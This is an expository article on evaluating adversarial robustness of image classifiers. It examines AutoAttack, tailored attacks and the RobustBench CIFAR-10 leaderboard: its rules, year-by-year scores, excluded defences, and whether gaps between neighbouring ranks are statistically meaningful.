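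A defence that counts as broken on this benchmark is not necessarily worthless. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half its clean accuracy, so it would count as unbroken. MMA, at 84.36% and 41.44%, falls just under half and would count as broken, though it is less than three points lower on both measures. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings.

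### Comparing results from unequal effort

Adaptive attacks give tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy than fixed ones, but the computation they use varies greatly. Against k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradients in each of 100 steps, or 2 million per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack uses. Against Mixup inference, they ran 50 steps with 15 blended images each, about 750 gradients, and stopped because of the computation required. They expected more steps or repetitions to lower its 43.9% robust accuracy further, so that figure doesn't establish that Mixup inference is more robust than ME-Net, at 32%.

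The result also depends on who attacks and when they stop. If the researchers who attacked "Ensemble everything everywhere" had stopped after averaging gradients, they would have published a robust accuracy of 27.5% instead of 10.9%. Developers who attack their own defence have less reason than rivals to keep trying. New attack code can also contain errors that users would probably have found in a tool as widely used as AutoAttack.

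*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) falls between a fixed test and attacks designed for each defence. It tests nine defences against the same adaptive attacker, who cannot see inside the network, and varies that attacker's strength. This makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker with less access may miss more adversarial examples.

For adversarially trained networks, a fixed test such as AutoAttack misses very little. Gowal and colleagues' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 44.05% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 53.07% for the TRADES network, and AutoAttack gives 44.04% and 53.08%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, though it scales poorly with network size and does not carry over to other threat models. AutoAttack is least reliable for defences that use randomness, unusual ways of combining scores, or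 extra computation at prediction time.

The two kinds of test are therefore more useful together, because a fixed attack gives every network the same minimum test and a tailored attack can reveal inflated figures. Researchers can combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does with its own four attacks. If a network classifies 5,500 of 10,000 images correctly under AutoAttack, 5,200 under a tailored attack and 5,000 under both, the best estimate of its robust accuracy is 50%. A table that lists the AutoAttack result, this combined figure and the number of gradient computations lets readers compare defences under equal conditions and see how hard anyone has tried to break each one.

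## The public leaderboard RobustBench: its rules, its results and the objections to it

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that gives each network's AutoAttack score and, where someone has found a stronger attack, the lower score from that attack. Croce and colleagues launched it in 2020. Researchers had already tried several other ways of comparing defences in public, but the best known ranked attacks instead of defences.

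### Earlier public comparisons

For their *cifar10 challenge* in 2017, Mądry and colleagues published the code and architecture of one network but kept its weights secret. Anyone could submit an attack made without the weights. On 10 December 2017 the group released the weights, closed this stage and set up a leaderboard for attackers with full access to the network. Because the network stayed the same, each new leading attack gave a tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy. The group hoped that developers of later defences would run similar challenges, which would make results easier to reproduce and compare. It ran the same kind of contest for handwritten digits, the *mnist challenge*, which stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

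Such a contest is of little use for comparing attacks once the best ones find almost the same adversarial examples. By 2021, the leading attack on the CIFAR-10 network was 0.03 percentage points (three test images) ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points (four images) ahead of the third. Croce and colleagues also suspected that some attacks had become overfitted to this network and the TRADES network, because researchers had tested so many attacks on the same two.

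Other projects compared many defences, but each had a weakness that Croce and colleagues wanted to avoid. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had a deadline, so they covered only the best defences of the time. The website RobustML collected developers' claims and outside attacks on them, but its organisers required no baseline attack and volunteers submitted too few attacks. The RayS leaderboard used the same attack on every network, but that attack uses only the predicted class, and the robustness figures tended to be even higher than those in the original papers. RobustBench runs the same strong attack on every network and also includes results from outside attacks.

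### How RobustBench ranks a network

RobustBench's l-infinity table for CIFAR-10 limits changes to 8/255 and ranks networks by robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves, so developers can't choose the attack. They have promised to replace AutoAttack with any attack that needs no tuning and is consistently stronger on many networks for about the same computation. Separate tables cover other data sets, changes limited by their overall size (l2), and ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur.

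Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence that a fixed attack can't test reliably.

| Excluded defence | Why a fixed attack is unreliable |
|---|---|
| Gradient of zero, for example because the network rounds its input | Gradient attacks fail, attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs adapting to each defence |
| Random choices during prediction | The answer can change from run to run, and averaging noisy gradients is not always enough |
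| Optimisation loop during prediction | Gradients through the loop are very hard or expensive to compute, and attacks usually need hand-made losses |

Gradient masking can still occur in a network that satisfies these rules. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it 30 times instead of once, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

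If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench lists the lower accuracy as the best known robust accuracy and ranks the network by it. Anyone can submit such a result.

A further column marks networks that used extra data, often the 500,000 photographs selected by Carmon and colleagues. The mark does not cover generated images, which are mentioned only in a note under the paper's title. Nicholas Carlini published a copy of the full table from 2024 in a test task for language models. The top two networks in that copy have no extra-data mark, although each was trained on 50 million generated images.

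The limit also differs slightly between networks. Notes in the 2024 copy show that seven of its 95 rows use 0.031 instead of 8/255. For the networks discussed earlier, that difference changes the score by about half a point, enough to move an entry several places where scores are close together.

RobustBench also distributes the weights of most listed networks in a collection called the Model Zoo. Researchers can load any of these networks by name with two lines of code, so it is easy to test a new attack on dozens of them instead of the usual two. Croce and colleagues used the collection to study other properties of robust networks and found that most were underconfident, meaning they gave their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 21% for the robust networks and 4% for an ordinary one.

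### One entry from submission to rank

The instructions in the software package by Croce and colleagues use the early-stopping network of Rice and colleagues as an example. To submit a network, a developer calls a function that measures clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on all 10,000 images. The function writes both results, 85.34% and 53.42% for the example network, to a record file. The developer adds the paper's title and authors, the architecture (WRN-34-20), whether training used extra data, and the robust accuracy reported in the paper (58%).

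The developer then fills in a form on the project's GitHub page and shares the weights, either publicly or only with the maintainers. A public paper must describe the method. RobustBench can list a network temporarily without its weights, but marks it as unverified and may remove it later.

Rice and colleagues' network has kept its score of 53.42%, but better networks have overtaken it. It ranked 17th in a version of RobustBench's site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about the end of 2020. It ranked 61st in Carlini's copy from 2024 and 62nd in the package table of April 2025, which leaves out networks that are not in the Model Zoo.

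### The best score year by year

The table below gives the best new result of each year, dated by the conference, journal or preprint that RobustBench lists. The right-hand column includes only networks with no extra-data mark and no note about generated images. The 2024 figure in the middle column comes from the package by Croce and colleagues, and all other figures come from Carlini's copy.

| Year | Best new network | Best new network without extra or generated images |
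|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 53.08% (limit 0.031) |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 57.71% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 57.09% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 58.09% |

Since 2020, the best overall score has risen by 7.8 points, but the best score without additional images has risen by only 1.0. In the 2024 copy, the highest-ranked network trained without additional images is 34th. The 33 networks above it therefore don't show which training method works best on CIFAR-10's own photographs. The ten best networks trained without additional images are within 1.3 points of one another.

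The right-hand column understates the progress in methods because the networks differ in size. The 57.14% in 2020 came from a WRN-70-16, and the 58.04% in 2022 came from a WRN-34-10, which has about a sixth as many parameters. The 2019 TRADES network is also a WRN-34-10, so the best result for this architecture without additional images rose by 5 points between 2019 and 2022. The rise would be slightly larger if TRADES had been tested at the full 8/255.

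### The standings of April 2025 and the state of the project

Version 1.1.1 of the package dates from 11 April 2025 and lists 75 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These are the first five.

| Place | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
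| 4 | RaWRN-70-16, a redesigned Wide ResNet | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In their 2021 paper, Croce and colleagues observed that every highly robust network still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one. The leading network on the leaderboard now has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the undefended network they list for comparison.

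By October 2026 these standings are 18 months old, and a newer network may have passed 73.71%. According to a record from late August 2025, the project's repository was still open to changes, but Croce and colleagues had last updated it on 31 March 2025. The code received ten updates in the year before that record, and the maintainers took about two months on average to close a request. RobustBench was thus still in use and maintained in 2025, although a new submission might wait some time to be listed.

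### What stronger attacks have changed

Carlini's copy lists the AutoAttack score and the best known score side by side. They differ for 14 of the 94 defended networks.

| Stronger evaluation | Networks | Reduction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with MultiTargeted | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 points |
| Adaptive version of AutoAttack | 1 | 0.37 points |
| AutoAttack with examples transferred from a related network | 1 | 7.08 points |
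| 30 runs of Square Attack, with one of APGD | 1 | 11.10 points |

For the first eleven networks, the change is at most 13 images out of 10,000. All eleven come from groups that used AutoAttack with MultiTargeted as their standard test, and three were among the ten best in the table. For ordinary adversarial training, this confirms that AutoAttack comes close to the strongest known attacks.

The 7-point reduction changed the top of the ranking. One group took a network with a best known accuracy of 66.56% and added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The new network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first even in the 2024 copy. Adversarial examples made on the original network then lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, which put it 12th. The added block had apparently hidden the gradient without making the network more robust.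 In the copy, RobustBench flags only the results for this network and k-winners-take-all as unreliable.

However, the flag is "unknown" for 31 of the defended networks, mostly older ones, so it can't be used to confirm every other network's score. Outside attackers have also contributed little to the table. In 12 of the 14 cases, the lower score came from the defence's own developers, and Croce and colleagues obtained the one for k-winners-take-all. Only successful attacks change a score, so outsiders may have attacked other networks and failed. But a network without a lower second score may also be one that nobody has attacked in any other way.

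RobustBench's note on k-winners-take-all shows that the leaderboard result and the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues are for different networks. The adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 0.16%, while the network in the leaderboard is a DenseNet-121.

MeanSparse, a step added to a network after training, is a less dramatic example. Its developers announced that it raised the accuracy of the RaWRN-70-16 from 71.07% to 72.08%. The package by Croce and colleagues lists that network with MeanSparse at 68.94%, which is 2.1 points below the original. In all six such pairs across the package's tables, the network with MeanSparse scores lower than its apparent original, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. A stronger attack probably explains the drop from the announced figure, although the package gives only the final score.

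One row in the 2024 copy has both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. Its network was trained so that its robustness can be proved, and the proof covers 32.24% of the test images. Under AutoAttack the network still classifies 32.64% correctly, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 images. Training for provable robustness lowers its clean accuracy to 44.73%. Nobody knows the true robust accuracy of the networks at the top of the table nearly as precisely.

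Quicker checks are useful for finding obvious failures but not for ranking defences. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues test the robust self-training network on 50 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks, which takes under half a minute. The network classifies 46 images correctly before the attacks. The first attack makes it misclassify 19 of these and the second one more, leaving 26 of 50, or 52%. With fewer attacks, the short test should give a higher figure than the full evaluation's 59.53%, but with 50 images the standard error is 7 points, about the size of the gap.

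### Whether the attacks are realistic and the results carry over to larger images

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021, last revised February 2024), Lorenz and colleagues agree that RobustBench is a difficult test, but they question whether the changes AutoAttack makes to images are realistic and whether results on small images hold for larger ones.

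There are good reasons to doubt that RobustBench's test conditions are realistic. Real attackers seldom have a network's weights, and they need not limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255. Attacks such as PGD also change many pixel values by the full amount allowed, which can leave a regular pattern that a separate program might detect. A defender who can reject suspicious images may therefore be safer than the score indicates.

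But robust accuracy covers every change within the limit, so the network fails on an image if AutoAttack finds any adversarial example for it, even a conspicuous one that a real attacker might not choose. A detector would be part of the defence, and would itself need testing against an attacker who knows about it. The objection is stronger as a warning about how well the score predicts safety in use. Croce and colleagues accept that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee it.

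RobustBench's tables allow a rough check of the second doubt. ImageNet images, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, have 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, and their limit is 4/255. Seven methods appear in both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables of the package by Croce and colleagues. Where a method has several entries, the figure below is its best.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
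|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to a trained network | 73.10% | 58.92% |
| Redesigned Wide ResNet | 71.07% | 48.94% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 69.71% | 58.50% |
| Data filtering | 58.09% | 40.60% |
| XCiT-L12, a vision transformer | 57.58% | 47.60% |
| Robustness library, ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 29.22% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.21% | 26.24% |

The seven methods rank in a similar order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with two neighbouring pairs reversed, but the gaps between them change much more. The redesigned Wide ResNet is 13.5 points ahead of XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points ahead on ImageNet, while data filtering goes from half a point ahead of XCiT-L12 to 7 points behind. Most of the methods use a different network for each data set, so image size is not the only cause. Still, a lead on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of an equal lead on larger photographs.

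### One limit and one kind of change

The table tests only one kind of change to the images, at one limit, and a network's rank also depends on these choices. Croce and colleagues illustrate this in their tutorial with 1,000 test images under heavy artificial fog.

| Network | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Robustness library, ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
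| Early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Robust self-training | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The undefended network is far more accurate on foggy images than all three defended ones, and among those three, the least robust under AutoAttack does best. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average over many kinds of corruption. On that average, a WRN-70-16 trained for the l-infinity limit reaches 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for the undefended network. Its counterpart trained for an l2 limit reaches 88.23%, so the choice of norm alone makes a difference of over 5 points.

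RobustBench keeps a separate table for each kind of change. This makes each table clear, but it does not show which single network is most robust to all of them. A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, measures this by testing each network against several kinds of attack.

A single limit also puts methods with other aims at a disadvantage. Of the last four defended networks in the package table, three come from methods designed to speed up adversarial training, and the fourth comes from MMA, which does not aim at one fixed limit. Their low places show that they are less robust at 8/255, but their developers may have accepted this in exchange for something else. The full leaderboard includes some of these aims in notes under the titles, but they do not affect the rank.

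A network's average robust accuracy also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained for the l-infinity limit had especially low robust accuracy on deer. More robust networks generally had smaller differences between classes. But MART had noticeably larger differences than other methods with about the same robust accuracy, so two networks with equal scores can fail on quite different images.

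### Defences without a rank

The rules exclude whole lines of research, including randomised defences and purification with diffusion models, so first place on RobustBench does not show that a defence is the best of any kind. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules can bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them once someone develops a reliable standard test. They acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and make proofs possible. But they argue that most excluded defences without a proof only make attacks harder, and that an inflated score would do more harm than a missing one. The collapse of "Ensemble everything everywhere" under a tailored attack supports this argument.

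A defence can also be missing because nobody submitted it. Neither CAT nor IAAT appears in the 2024 copy or the package table. CAT's reported 73.16% under PGD would have led the leaderboard until 2024. Its code is public, so someone could train the network and test it by the leaderboard's rules, which would be much more informative than the compiled table. MART is listed, but its 56.29% comes from a WRN-28-10 trained on extra data, so it can't replace the MART figure in Cheng and colleagues' table.

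### Tuning to a known attack and known images

AutoAttack's code and CIFAR-10's test images are public. Developers can therefore test many versions of a defence and submit the best one. Suppose that ten versions are equally robust and that their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the ten will on average be

1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46 points

too high. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, because choosing a checkpoint or a setting by its test score has the same effect.

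RobustBench accepts outside results because a different attack can expose a defence tuned to the benchmark's own. This protection depends on how many people submit such results. A developer could also learn to avoid the flag without realising it, by discarding every version that triggers it and keeping those in which all four attacks fail for reasons it does not detect.

The evidence on overfitting to the test images is more reassuring. Croce and colleagues tested the listed networks on other collections of photographs with the same ten classes, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble the original. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on these images too. If developers had only fitted their networks to the original 10,000 images, this advantage should have disappeared. But the check dates from 2021, and a clear trend across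 many networks is weak evidence about a difference of half a percentage point between two of them.

### Gaps between neighbouring places

Among the 75 defended networks in the package table, half of the gaps between neighbouring scores are smaller than 0.25 points, or 25 images. The scores in places 37 to 56 all lie within two points of each other, and three pairs of neighbours have exactly the same score.

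Because all networks face the same 10,000 images, a paired comparison is the right way to judge a gap. Let b be the number of images on which only the higher-ranked network withstands the attack, and c the number on which only the lower-ranked one does. Then, with n = 10,000,

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The leaderboard gives b − c but not b + c, the number of images on which the networks' results differ. The formula can be turned round to find the largest b + c at which the gap would still exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance:

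b + c < ( (b − c) / 1.96 )²

| Places | Gap in points | Gap in images | Significant if the results differ on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 61 | about 970 images |
| 2 and 3 | 1.51 | 151 | any possible number |
| 3 and 4 | 0.52 | 52 | about 700 images |
| 4 and 5 | 0.38 | 38 | about 375 images |
| Typical neighbours | 0.25 | 25 | about 160 images |

If the top two networks failed on unrelated images, their results would differ on about 3,900 images, and the lead of 61 images would be less than one standard error. But the second network seems to be the first network with MeanSparse added, so the two probably fail on nearly the same images. If their results differ on 400 images, the standard error is 20 images (0.20 points) and the lead is about three times as large, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

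The fourth and fifth networks have different architectures and were trained separately. If their results differ on one image in ten, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, and the gap of 0.38 points is only 1.2 times that. Typical neighbours in the table would be distinguishable only if their results agreed on more than 98% of the images, which is unlikely for two networks trained separately. A difference of one place in the middle of the table therefore usually means little, but a gap of 1.5 points or more is hard to explain by the choice of test images alone.

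Because the weights are shared, anyone can find the missing number by loading two networks from the Model Zoo, attacking both, and counting b and c. This removes the uncertainty about the images but not the variation between training runs.

Small technical choices can also change a network's rank. When Croce and colleagues corrected how they resized images for the ImageNet corruptions table in May 2022, the top two networks swapped places. In the 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 table, a network trained with geometry-aware weighting of its images ranks one place above robust self-training, at 59.64% against 59.53%, but it was tested at a limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. If this network's accuracy too falls by 5 points for each additional 1/255, testing it at the full 8/255 would lower it to about 59.2% and reverse the order.
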